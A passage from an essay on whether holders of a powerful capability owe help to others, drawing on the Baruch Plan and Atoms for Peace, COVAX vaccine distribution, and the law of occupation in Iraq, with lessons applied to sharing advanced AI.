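Truman chose Baruch as negotiator largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and altered the plan. He allowed mines to stay in private or national ownership under the authority's supervision. He also wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and insisted that no country be able to veto it. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could block such a penalty in the Security Council, including one against itself. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs only after the system of control was working and the punishments were in place.

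The veto became the main public dispute, though it had little practical importance. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could act against it, and even declare war, whatever the UN Charter said. The Soviet Union, however, relied on the veto for protection in the United Nations, where the United States and its allies had most of the votes. Baruch's position on the veto gave the Soviet government a respectable reason to refuse the plan and added almost no security.

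Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. According to *RUSSIAN VIEWS ON ATOMIC ENERGY*, a newspaper report of the time, countries would first ban atomic weapons, then destroy existing stocks within three months and, within six months, pass laws to punish violations. Arrangements for checking compliance would come later, and the veto would stay. In July he told a private meeting that no inspection could guarantee peace, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL*.

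The Soviet Union then softened its stated position a little. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with its own inspection bodies, according to cables from his files described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had suggested it because American delegates were attacking the Soviet plan for lacking any provision for control. The cables do not show that either man wanted an agreement, and the Soviet Union later accepted only periodic inspection of plants that governments had declared.

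America's friends were uneasy too. Time reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked American inflexibility, and that only Australia and Brazil still supported Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown. But on 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a *New York Herald Tribune* story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and it never took effect.

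The talks dragged on until November 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its own bomb on 29 August that year. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, had expected the Soviets to need about twenty years, but Bush and Conant's much shorter estimate was nearly right.

### Why the offer failed

Each side wanted the other to take the first serious risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits early, while the United States kept making bombs. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Russians had only two cards, American ignorance of their science and of their uranium, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. If the United States had abandoned the plan at that point, it would have lost very little. Gromyko's plan had the same fault in reverse, since the United States would have destroyed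 its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

Inspection made the problem worse. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any system open enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack by revealing where its atomic sites were. Better-designed stages might have balanced the concessions, but they could not have removed this danger while only one side had bombs.

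The two governments also trusted each other very little. They were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and in early 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his bombs either. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes. They think agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power on both sides or Stalin's death in 1945. Their account of Soviet motives is less certain than their account of American ones, because historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

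Even if Stalin would have refused any offer, the United States may still have owed a more generous one. It could have opened its own plants to inspectors while asking to see Soviet mines, or stopped making new bombs during the talks. Pausing production would have been a real sacrifice when it had so few bombs. But Baruch had acknowledged heavy obligations, and an obligation is not very heavy if the holder need take no risk until everyone else has complied.

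The offer also left the United States to judge its own performance. Baruch promised that the country would give up the bomb once there was an "adequate" system of control, subject to American constitutional processes. No other government could force the United States to accept that a system was adequate. If a duty comes from power that nobody can check, and that power also lets its holder decide when the duty applies, others have good reason to doubt that the holder will ever perform it.

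### The case for using the monopoly by force

Some people thought that the United States should use its monopoly, while it lasted, to impose a settlement. Several American generals favoured a preventive attack. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum threatening to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. Even the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was well known for his pacifism, supported this kind of pressure.

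Zaidi and Dafoe quote a man who heard Russell make the argument in a speech. As the man recalled it, Russell said that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, that history showed two such rivals would sooner or later go to war, and that this war would be infinitely worse than either world war. The man remembered Russell concluding that the only way to prevent it was for the United States to attack before the Soviet Union was armed. The Russell scholar David Blitz gives a milder account, in which Russell wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. The difference is important because a threat could succeed without killing anyone. In a BBC interview in 1959, Russell said he had hoped the Russians would give way, but he accepted that anyone who threatens war must be prepared to have their bluff called.

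Critics can attack the argument on its own terms, since a preventive war would probably not have worked. American planners did not know where many of the targets were, and the Soviet atomic sites were widely scattered. Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate that a war would have killed millions of Soviet people and hundreds of thousands or even millions in allied countries. Soviet troops would probably have occupied Europe for at least a year. Those people would have suffered most of the harm from a policy they had no vote on. Some American officials also thought that starting such a war would violate their country's principles. Russell had treated a war between the two countries as practically certain, but they faced each other with large nuclear arsenals for four decades without fighting directly, though they may have been lucky.

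Russell was right that the holder of a temporary monopoly may be able to prevent a danger that it could not prevent later. If it has a duty to keep others safe, that duty is most urgent while the monopoly lasts. But this reasoning can justify almost any violence, because the feared disaster is always larger than the harm proposed. Modern plans to use a lead in AI to hold back competitors have the same problem. The duty of restraint must therefore limit the methods used to fulfil a duty to stabilise the world.

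### Atoms for Peace

By December 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain both had nuclear weapons, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to give up. In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly that month, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the easier step of having governments contribute uranium and other nuclear materials to an international agency, which would distribute them for medicine, farming and electricity, particularly in regions short of power. The 1946 plan had made the benefits of atomic energy part of an agreement to abolish the bomb, but under Atoms for Peace, as Eisenhower's programme came to be called, countries could receive them while the nuclear powers kept their arsenals.

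Congress changed the law in 1954 to allow such exports, and the United States then signed agreements with dozens of countries. It supplied research reactors and their fuel, trained foreign scientists, and released much technical information at a conference in Geneva in 1955. Recipients promised to use what they got only for peaceful purposes and usually agreed to let American inspectors check. The programme had aims besides helping people. It was good publicity in the Cold War and gave American firms an early position in a new export market.

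The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957. Governments never gave it the large store of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described. Its main work became providing technical help and inspecting nuclear sites, where inspectors compare a country's records of nuclear material with what they find. It owns no mines or power stations. A history from Y-12, the American nuclear plant at Oak Ridge, points out that the agency relies on the inspection methods that the 1946 plan had rejected as the main form of control. Governments could accept inspection because it demanded much less of them than international ownership would have.

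The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 1970, turned this help into a legal obligation. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted the agency's inspections. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. All members must facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful use, and those able to do so must help others develop it, with due consideration for poorer regions. Article VI also requires members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

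The duty now rested on a promise instead of Truman's sacred trust, which made it easier to identify who could claim help. A treaty member that renounced the bomb could ask for help as a right. But Article IV does not specify how much help anyone must give, and suppliers have argued ever since that they may withhold the plants best suited to making bomb material. Many recipients object that this lets the countries that already have bombs decide what everyone else may safely have.

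### What sharing cost

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes. There were no international inspections, because the International Atomic Energy Agency did not yet exist. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and used it in a nuclear explosion on 18 May 1974. The Indian government called the explosion peaceful, and it had not broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it had never joined. Canada replied that a nuclear explosive is a weapon whatever its owner calls it, and ended its nuclear assistance. The main exporting countries then began to coordinate their rules on what to sell and to whom, forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

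India is one case, and its very capable scientists might have succeeded without the reactor. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann looked for a general pattern in more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He tested whether countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme, and more likely to end up with a bomb, after controlling for other influences such as industrial strength and military threats.

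Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that suppliers usually considered harmless, such as training scientists or building research reactors. He argues that civilian help makes a bomb cheaper and gives a country experts who can handle nuclear materials, so a government that never intended to build one may reconsider when a dangerous neighbour appears. He concluded that every form of nuclear assistance carries some risk of proliferation.

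Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so any such result depends on very few cases. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for a reactor. Four scholars published objections in *International Security* in 2010, alongside Fuhrmann's reply. One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had argued in *Importing the Bomb* (2009) that a narrower kind of help is important, such as bomb designs or plants that make bomb material. The political scientist Nicholas Miller made a broader challenge in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He accepts that a nuclear energy programme increases a country's technical ability to build a bomb, but argues that it also makes a secret weapons programme easier for others to detect, and that a country relying on foreign fuel and equipment has more to lose from sanctions.

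Fuhrmann and Miller are partly measuring different things, because a research reactor and some training make a country less dependent on its suppliers than a set of power stations does. Their findings together suggest that suppliers should worry most about help that leaves lasting skills but no continuing dependence. Unfortunately, recipients often value that help most. A hospital that receives radioactive tracers from abroad gets the benefit without the risk, but its country learns little and the supplier can stop deliveries at any time.

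### How far the comparison with AI goes

Zaidi and Dafoe chose the nuclear case because a powerful new technology appeared suddenly, could bring benefits as well as destruction, and set off a race between states. It is also a rare case in which influential people in a country with a monopoly seriously considered giving it up. They think it shows that proposals which would normally seem naive can become official policy when people are frightened enough, though the support may be shallow and brief. Baruch's team, for instance, supported international control only while it required no substantial sacrifice from the United States.

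They also list many ways AI differs from nuclear technology. Governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, but private companies develop most AI, so an offer like Truman's would have to come from a company, or from a government that first took control of one. AI was already in use across the world economy when they wrote in 2021, whereas nuclear energy had almost no commercial use in 1946. An authority that owned every dangerous AI activity would therefore have to interfere with far more businesses than one that owned uranium mines. Nuclear tests and supply chains are also easier to monitor than AI work.

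Once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such limit to the strategic value of AI. If they are right, the holder of an AI lead would always gain something by keeping it, and would be even less likely than the United States in 1946 to think it was time to share.

People had also seen what atomic bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while a dangerous AI system may give no comparable warning, which makes agreement on AI harder. But Zaidi and Dafoe thought that today's great powers know much more about each other than Truman and Stalin did, and that their interests conflict less. The second claim depends heavily on relations between the United States and China.

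Other writers draw more definite lessons. The campaign group ControlAI argues in *Cold War to Code War* that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity, and that agreements on AI should make this politically easier. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The history from 1946 to 1957 is consistent with both. But Zaidi and Dafoe warn that it is only one case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome, so they rely more on how people reasoned and bargained than on how events turned out.

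The comparison between sharing AI and Atoms for Peace fails because the supplier's control over what it shares is different. A country that supplies a reactor can refuse to send more fuel, and inspectors can count the fuel rods. A developer that hands over a copy of an AI model cannot get it back, and the recipient can make more copies at almost no cost. If the developer instead keeps the model on its own computers and sells access, it can cut off a user who misuses the model, as Canada cut off nuclear supplies to India, but it can also cut off a user who merely disagrees with it. Any AI treaty that offers a share of the benefits in exchange for restraint would have to deal with both problems.

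## Covid-19 vaccines and the duty to share a life-saving technology

Covid-19 vaccines were easier to share than nuclear reactors because nobody could turn them into weapons, but there were too few doses. For much of 2021, a few companies and the governments that had ordered early decided who else would get them. None of them had decisive control, since several companies had working vaccines and governments could regulate them all. But this made little difference to a nurse in Malawi, who had no say in what any of them did.

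### A pooled purchase

In 2020 three international bodies set up COVAX to buy vaccines jointly and divide them among all the countries that joined. The three were the World Health Organization (WHO), the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, and Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. At the time nobody knew which vaccines would work. In *COVAX explained*, Gavi's chief executive, Seth Berkley (2020), put the chance of success at about 7% for a vaccine still in laboratory and animal tests and 20% for one already in human trials. A government that backed a single vaccine would probably get nothing, so COVAX planned to order many and share whichever succeeded.

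Under COVAX, governments that could afford it would order enough doses for 10% to 50% of their people and pay part of the price in advance. A separate fund, financed mainly from foreign aid, would buy doses for 92 poorer countries. COVAX would supply all participating countries at the same rate, in proportion to population. No country would get doses for more than 20% of its people until COVAX had offered that much to every other country, except those that had asked for less. The first 20% would cover health workers and the people most likely to die of Covid-19. COVAX aimed to have two billion doses by the end of 2021.

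COVAX let its members make their own deals with manufacturers. Berkley presented it to the richest countries as an insurance policy in case those deals failed. This probably helped persuade them to join, but it also let them compete with COVAX for the same doses.

### Why fewer than half the doses arrived in time

By June 2021, COVAX had signed contracts for 2.155 billion doses to be delivered that year, more than its target, according to Gavi's *COVAX update* (2021). It delivered 957 million, most of them late in the year. *The COVID-19 pandemic and access to vaccines in Latin America* gives a total of only 190 million by September.

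Rich governments had signed deals with manufacturers first. According to *Against vaccine nationalism* (2021), by the end of 2020 Canada had secured enough doses to vaccinate its whole population nine times over. Canada had reason to order so much, since it could not tell which vaccines would succeed, but its orders also put it near the front of several queues. In *Planning for future COVID-19 vaccine procurement*, Teerawattananon, Botwright and Ozturk (2022) explain that manufacturers first supplied countries that had invested in research and signed early. When production fell behind, buyers had little power to make suppliers deliver on time. *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* describes rich countries' separate deals as the most important cause of the shortfall.

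Export limits made sharing vaccines even harder. One Indian company provided nearly three-quarters of COVAX's early supply, and India banned vaccine exports when a huge wave of infections hit in March 2021. *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world* puts the immediate loss to COVAX at 90 million doses. The United States also restricted exports for a time.

Money also came too late. By September 2020 the fund for poorer countries had raised about $700 million of the $2 billion it needed by the end of the year. It reached $2 billion in November, but Gavi (2023) acknowledged when COVAX closed that the initial lack of cash had limited its ability to sign early contracts. Donors eventually gave more than $10 billion. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Vaccine nationalism* (2021) pointed out that new money could no longer undo the worst immediate effects, because other buyers had already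 reserved much of the current production.

COVAX had supplied nearly two billion doses by the time it closed in December 2023, including 74% of the doses that low-income countries received. Gavi estimates that it helped prevent at least 2.7 million deaths in the poorer countries it served. That is a large achievement, but COVAX could not help people who died before its doses arrived.

### What the shortfall cost

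*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many deaths vaccines prevented up to 8 December 2021, and how many more they would have prevented if countries had met their vaccination targets. By that date, about 69% of people in high-income countries had received a full course, compared with under 4% in low-income countries.

The researchers modelled the spread of the virus, accounting for age, hospital capacity and the vaccines each country used. They fitted the model to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. Because many countries do not register all deaths, the main estimates use excess deaths, those above the number expected in a normal year. The researchers then ran the model without vaccines, keeping the underlying trend in transmission the same, and counted the extra deaths. To study the 20% and 40%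 coverage targets, they sped up vaccination in the model for each country that had fallen short, until it just reached the target.

| Deaths prevented in the first year | World | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| By the vaccination that took place | 19.8 million | 180,300 |
| Further deaths, if every country eligible for COVAX's aid had reached 20% | 156,900 | 81,750 |
| Further deaths, if every country had reached the WHO's 40% target | 599,300 | 200,000 |

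In low-income countries, reaching 20% vaccination coverage would have prevented 45% more deaths than vaccines actually did, and reaching 40% would have prevented 111% more. The 95% credible intervals for the additional deaths prevented are 75,430 to 88,200 at 20% coverage and 187,900 to 211,900 at 40%. Under the model, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true figure.

These ranges understate the real uncertainty because they don't account for possible errors in the model's main assumptions. When Watson and colleagues fitted the model to officially reported deaths, they estimated that vaccines had prevented only about 20,000 deaths in low-income countries, a ninth of the main estimate. They assumed that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines, though many would probably have taken more precautions. They also assumed that an infected person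 of a given age was equally likely to die in every country.

The model also adds doses in poor countries without removing them from rich ones, so it does not measure the net effect of sharing a fixed supply. On average, 10,000 doses prevented about 46 deaths in high-income countries and 26 in low-income ones, partly because rich countries had better access to the most effective vaccines. But these averages include doses given to the oldest people. The doses that rich countries gave to healthy teenagers would probably have saved more lives in countries that had not yet vaccinated their nurses.

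Gavi (2022) reported that COVAX had exceeded its aim of making enough vaccine available for 20% of the people in the poorer countries it served, but Watson and colleagues count 41 countries that had not fully vaccinated 20% of their people by early December. Both can be right, because Gavi's figure is a total across all the countries and counts doses supplied, including any that people had not yet received.

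### How long a government may put its own people first

In Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of Global Vaccine Distribution, Part One, with Cécile Fabre* (2021), Fabre, a political philosopher at Oxford, describes two extreme views. Radical cosmopolitans think borders are morally irrelevant, so a government should send doses wherever they are most needed, while radical nationalists think a government must give its own people absolute priority. The human-rights argument for sharing essential medicines does not settle who should get doses first, because everyone has a claim to the vaccine.

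Fabre and eleven colleagues proposed a compromise in *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (2021). Under their proposal, a government may keep the doses it needs to bring deaths among its residents down to the level of a bad influenza season, and must share the rest. It may not count deaths that it could prevent by reasonable measures such as masks and air filters. "Residents" includes immigrants without legal status. The count includes deaths from the virus and deaths from other illnesses that happen because hospitals are full of Covid patients.

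Influenza is the benchmark because societies already live with it, vaccinating people but not closing schools or borders. *Sobre la ética del nacionalismo de las vacunas* (Emanuel, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023), the Spanish version of the paper, uses the example of the 2017–18 American flu season, which killed about 60,000 people, or 0.2 per thousand. At that rate, a country of ten million would lose about 2,000 people in a year. If Covid was killing people there at twice that rate despite sensible precautions, the government could keep vaccinating at home. Once deaths fell below the flu rate, it could not keep doses merely so that people could stop wearing masks. By July 2021, Covid had killed almost 200,000 of Peru's 32.5 million people.

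The proposal counts only deaths, though the pandemic also left people disabled and kept children out of school. Emanuel and colleagues reply that death is irreversible and easier to measure in a crisis, and that a country with few deaths can usually reopen its schools and shops. They concede that the benchmark would not suit poor countries, where influenza deaths may reflect a lack of money more than a risk people accept. However, the countries buying up the supply were mainly rich.

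Taxpayers in those countries might say that they paid for the research and the doses. Emanuel and colleagues answer that hospitals should not give scarce livers to whoever can pay most, and that no country develops a vaccine alone. Chile, for instance, supplies a tree extract used in several of the vaccines that were under development. The comparison with livers is not quite fair, because vaccines, unlike livers, might not exist if nobody paid for them. Their better reply is that countries that invested early are already rewarded by going first, which does not entitle them to keep everything.

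The opposite objection is harder to answer. Under this rule, a country with a moderate death rate may keep its doses while people elsewhere die at ten times that rate. Fabre does not think a fellow citizen's life should count for more than a foreigner's. She accepts the rule as second best because national governments are usually best at vaccinating their own people, and a government that let its residents die to help foreigners would lose the support it needed to keep helping them. The Oxford Uehiro Centre discusses an alternative, associated with the French president Emmanuel Macron, in which rich countries share part of their supply from the start. That would have reached people in poor countries sooner, though a small share might have let rich governments feel they had done enough.

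### What the vaccine companies owed

Many of the same philosophers also wrote about the manufacturers. In *What are the obligations of pharmaceutical companies in a global health emergency?*, Emanuel, Buchanan and colleagues (2021) argue that the companies had special obligations because nobody could end the pandemic without them. This is an argument from capacity to help, but they add that capacity alone does not determine what the companies owed. Any account of those obligations also had to get as many doses made as possible, distribute them by need, leave companies willing to respond to the next emergency, and let the public check what they were doing.

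The paper compares four approaches. Companies could charge rich countries more and poor ones less, but rich countries could still buy up the first doses. They could give up their patents and teach others to make the vaccine, but new factories would take months or years to start production. They could sell everything through one international body, which would be fairest in principle but require more trust between governments than existed. Or they could divide their output between direct sales and a body like COVAX. The paper favours this last approach, combined with tiered prices and shared know-how, mainly because companies had already signed so many contracts.

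Suppose the poorest countries need 30% of the available doses to reduce deaths. Companies should sell no more than 70% directly to other governments, and the poorest countries should get their 30% from the start. Companies should charge COVAX only what each extra dose costs to make, and publish their contracts and delivery plans. They should pay for harm caused by their own negligence, but society should share the cost of harm that reasonable care could not have prevented. If companies had done this, the rule about influenza would have done less damage, because rich governments would have had fewer doses to keep.

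Patents caused the sharpest disagreement. In October 2020 India and South Africa began a campaign to suspend patents and similar rights over Covid vaccines, and more than 100 countries eventually supported it. *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX* reports that COVAX took no firm position and said such negotiations were outside its work. Emanuel and colleagues think that companies did have a duty to share what they knew, because knowledge, unlike a dose, does not run out when someone else uses it. But they suspect that a shortage of skill and factories limited production more than patents did. They also warn that if companies had to share their knowledge without adequate payment, investors would put their money into other kinds of medicine. They suggest compensating companies with prizes or other public money.

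Bozorgmehr and Jahn (2021), in *Obligations in a global health emergency*, object that this concern for the industry's future protects the existing system. They point out that Brazil paid Pfizer twice what it had budgeted for all routine immunisation in 2021. *Relational solidarity and COVID-19* adds that governments paid for much of the research, so companies owe the public something in return. Public funding weakens the argument about incentives but does not defeat it, because a company that took less of the risk still needs some reward, though a smaller one. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much it needs while the contracts are secret, which is a good reason to publish them.

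Companies could also ask where a duty based on capacity stops. *The All-Stakeholders-Considered Case for Corporate Beneficence* discusses the business ethicist Thomas Dunfee's earlier argument about HIV in Africa, which limits the duty to "devastating, overwhelming instances of human need". Emanuel and colleagues similarly limit theirs by tying it to an emergency.

### Applying this to AI

Under the influenza rule, a government that was first to have an AI system able to repair software before criminals attacked it could protect its own hospitals first. Once losses from attacks had fallen to a level its people normally accept, the government would have to help others, even if more protection at home would still be useful. A company could not claim the same priority for its paying customers, because the argument depends on a government's responsibility for the people it governs. A state with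 decisive control could not claim this priority for long either, at least for protection against foreign attacks, because it would have little to fear from anyone.

However, the threshold would be harder to set, because influenza deaths are publicly recorded but there is no agreed level of acceptable danger from AI. If the holder set the level itself, it could keep putting off sharing, as Baruch's plan would have allowed the United States to do.

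Delays in sharing AI may matter even more than delays in sharing vaccines did. A country that gets a defensive system six months after criminals get an offensive one may already have suffered the attacks it needed to prevent. COVAX had willing members and signed contracts, but it lacked early cash and a firm place in the queue for doses. Gavi has since planned a fund that would make money available at the start of the next pandemic. A promise to share AI would need similar preparation, including reserving computing power before other customers booked it.

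Supply was only part of the problem. Immunisation programmes in poorer countries mostly served children, as Gavi notes, and many countries had no system for vaccinating adults. By May 2022 the WHO reported that there were more doses than countries were requesting, yet at the end of that year only about 22% of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose. Fabre warns against using this as an excuse not to help, because even a badly run programme saves lives, and donors can sometimes work through charities instead. That is difficult, though, and COVAX's reserve for people whom governments could not reach delivered only 2.5 million doses.

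Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, suggest an international partnership, modelled partly on the vaccine alliance Gavi, that would obtain advanced AI and provide it to people whom the market serves badly. They expect these people would also need training, infrastructure and local businesses able to use the technology, and they doubt whether the partnership would be an effective way to help poor countries develop. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh likewise call for technical support and for investment in the infrastructure needed to run AI in more parts of the world.

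Because an AI model costs almost nothing to copy, a developer that gives one away still has it, whereas a government that gives away a dose of vaccine has one fewer for its own people. This removes much of the case for putting one's own people first, but not all of it, because running a model takes chips and electricity, which can be as scarce as doses were in early 2021.

A capable model can also do harm in ways a vaccine cannot. If a corrupt official stole a shipment of vaccine, the worst likely result would be that it spoiled or went to the wrong people. Someone who stole a model that finds flaws in software could use it to attack the hospitals it was supposed to protect. Ho and colleagues think it may be difficult to spread the benefits of the most powerful systems without also spreading the dangers. The holder of such a system could therefore have a good reason to delay sharing it that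 countries with spare vaccine in 2021 did not have. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason for the delay.

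## Occupied Iraq and the duties that come with control itself

An army that occupies another country owes help to the people there because it controls their lives, whereas the vaccine companies owed help because they were able to give it. The main rules for occupiers are in the Hague Regulations of 1907 and the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949. An occupier must keep order and see that people have food and medicine, but it must also leave most of their laws alone, and it never gains sovereignty over the country. The United States and Britain acknowledged that they were occupying powers in Iraq in 2003, and they neglected some of these duties and exceeded some of these limits.

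### When control creates duties

Under Article 42 of the Hague Regulations, an army occupies territory only when it has actually established its authority there and can exercise it. The International Court of Justice applied this test in *Congo v. Uganda* (2005) to Ugandan troops, who had spread through the eastern Congo from 1998. The Court held that the presence of soldiers was not enough and that they must have replaced the local government's authority with their own. It found that they had done so in the district of Ituri, because the Ugandan commander created a new province there in June 1999 and appointed its governor. Uganda also admitted to "administrative control" of Kisangani airport, but the Court did not think this amounted to occupation.

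The judges did not all agree on which areas Uganda had occupied. *Separate opinion of Judge Kooijmans* concludes that Uganda had at first occupied every area it invaded, while *Separate opinion of Judge Parra-Aranguren* argues that it had not occupied even Ituri.

Uganda's reasons for being there did not affect its duties as an occupier. The Court found that the invasion gravely violated the ban on using force, but it treated this as separate from what Uganda owed the people it controlled. An occupier has the same duties whether or not its cause is good, and performing them well gives it no right to the territory.

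Control can also be partial. In an advisory opinion on the Palestinian territories, circulated by the United Nations (2025), the Court recalled that Israel withdrew its troops from Gaza in 2005 but kept control of Gaza's borders, the movement of people and goods, and the collection of import taxes. It held that Israel's duties had remained in proportion to its effective control and increased significantly when that control grew after October 2023. A few participants in the case denied that Israel was occupying Gaza.

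### What an occupier must do

Article 43 of the Hague Regulations requires an occupier to restore and ensure public order and safety "as far as possible". Dinstein (2011), in *The maintenance of law and order in occupied territories*, points out that this English wording is a translation of the binding French text. Lawyers usually read the French as covering civil life as well as order, so the duty extends to keeping schools, courts and markets working. Sassòli (2004), in *Article 43 of the Hague Regulations and Peace Operations*, describes order and civil life as an aim that the occupier must pursue by every lawful and proportionate means, so an occupier that does this and still fails has not broken the rule.

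Articles 55 and 56 of the Fourth Geneva Convention require an occupier to provide food, medical supplies and health care "to the fullest extent of the means available to it", and to bring in food and medical supplies from outside if local supplies are inadequate. A rich occupier therefore owes more than a poor one, although the duty comes from its control, not its wealth. If people still lack supplies, Article 59 requires the occupier to accept relief from other states and impartial charities and to help deliver it. Accepting this relief does not end the occupier's own duty to provide.

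Occupiers often say that security prevents them from doing these things. The opinion that the United Nations circulated accepts this reason only where a specific rule allows it. For example, an occupier may search aid convoys and set their routes, but it may not suspend all humanitarian work on security grounds.

The duty to keep order also covers violence by other people. In *Congo v. Uganda*, the Court held Uganda responsible for its own soldiers' crimes and for any "lack of vigilance" in preventing abuses by others in Ituri, including rebel groups acting on their own account. The Court cited reports that fighting between the Hema and Lendu peoples in August 2000 killed some 10,000 people, and that Ugandan troops stood by during killings. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005) shows that Uganda's responsibility depended heavily on control. Uganda had to take steps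 to stop even private persons from looting in Ituri, but it was not responsible for looting elsewhere by rebels it did not control. CounterVortex's *ICJ* reports that the Court later ordered Uganda to pay the Congo $325 million.

Even if no Ugandan soldier had hurt anyone in Ituri, Uganda would still have been in the wrong for tolerating violence by others in a district it governed.

### What an occupier may not do

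An occupier must respect the laws already in force "unless absolutely prevented". Fox (2012), in *Transformative occupation and the unilateralist impulse*, calls this the conservationist principle. The occupier is a trustee who looks after the country temporarily on behalf of its people. It can change a law to govern safely or to avoid enforcing something that violates basic human rights. It should not make changes that are meant to outlast the occupation and are unrelated to its immediate security or administration, because those decisions belong to the next government.

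A similar rule applies to public property. Kubo Mačák, writing for the Austrian aid network Globale Verantwortung, explains that an occupier is only the "administrator and usufructuary" of forests, farms and other natural resources. A usufructuary may use a property and take its produce but must preserve it, like a tenant who may pick the apples but not cut down the trees.

### Looting and the end of the Iraqi army

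American troops entered central Baghdad on 9 April 2003. Over the next few days, looters stripped government ministries, hospitals and the National Museum, and the troops mostly did not stop them. The United States already had notice of its duties. In March, UN Security Council Resolution 1472 had restated an occupier's duty to supply food and medicine, and Article 43 had been law for almost a century.

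American commanders could reply that they were still fighting a war. The ICJ has since accepted that heavy fighting can affect what an occupier must do in practice, although the fighting does not suspend the law of occupation. But the United States had chosen to invade with far fewer soldiers than its army chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, had told Congress it would need afterwards. Even if a lack of resources excuses some occupiers, it should not excuse one that could easily have brought more.

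In May the two governments set up the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) under the American diplomat Paul Bremer and gave it all executive, legislative and judicial power in Iraq. On 23 May Bremer dissolved the Iraqi army and the defence ministry. Maté reports in *Pillage Is Forbidden* that the CPA laid off hundreds of thousands of Iraqi workers in all. Soldiers received nothing until that summer, when the CPA began paying them stipends after angry protests. Some of them later joined the insurgency.

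Bremer argued afterwards that the army had already dissolved itself, since most of its soldiers had gone home. An occupier is also allowed to disarm an enemy's forces, so the order was not clearly illegal. But disbanding the army was hard to reconcile with the duty to restore public order, because the army might have helped to do so and many trained men were left with a grievance. Fox finds it "inconceivable" that a UN-led mission would have disbanded the whole army as one of its first acts.

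### Rewriting the economy

The CPA then remade Iraq's economic law. In September 2003, Order 39 replaced all existing law on foreign investment and let foreigners own Iraqi companies outright, except in banking, insurance and natural resource extraction. Previously, only citizens of Arab countries could invest this way. Other orders capped taxes at 15%, suspended customs duties and opened Iraqi companies to foreign shareholders. The CPA also announced plans to sell about 150 of Iraq's nearly 200 state-owned firms.

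Some of these measures went further than others. The customs order was to lapse once a sovereign Iraqi administration set its own tariffs, which is appropriate for a trustee. Order 39 left out oil and minerals, consistent with the rule on natural resources, but the rest of it permanently changed the economic system. Bremer wrote that he had consulted the Governing Council to make sure the changes were acceptable to Iraqis, but the CPA had appointed that council itself.

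The coalition argued that the UN Security Council (2003) had permitted the reforms. In Resolution 1483, adopted on 22 May, the Council called on the occupiers to promote the welfare of the Iraqi people through effective administration, and mentioned economic reconstruction and sustainable development. Scott Castle, the CPA's general counsel, added that Iraq's economic health was closely connected with its security. British government lawyers advised in June 2003 that the resolution authorised reforms beyond those the Hague and Geneva rules allowed, though some only in coordination with the UN's representative. Before the resolution, Britain's Attorney General had warned that major economic reforms would be unlawful without the Council's authority.

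The resolution's wording only partly supports this defence. The Council assigned economic reconstruction to the UN's Special Representative, working with the occupiers, but also told everyone concerned to comply with the Hague and Geneva rules. In Daphne Eviatar's New York Times article *Free Market Iraq? Not So Fast* (2004), David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, called the resolution "internally inconsistent". According to Fox, even lawyers who think Iraq weakened the conservationist principle generally accept only the CPA's political reforms and regard the economic ones as well beyond an occupier's powers.

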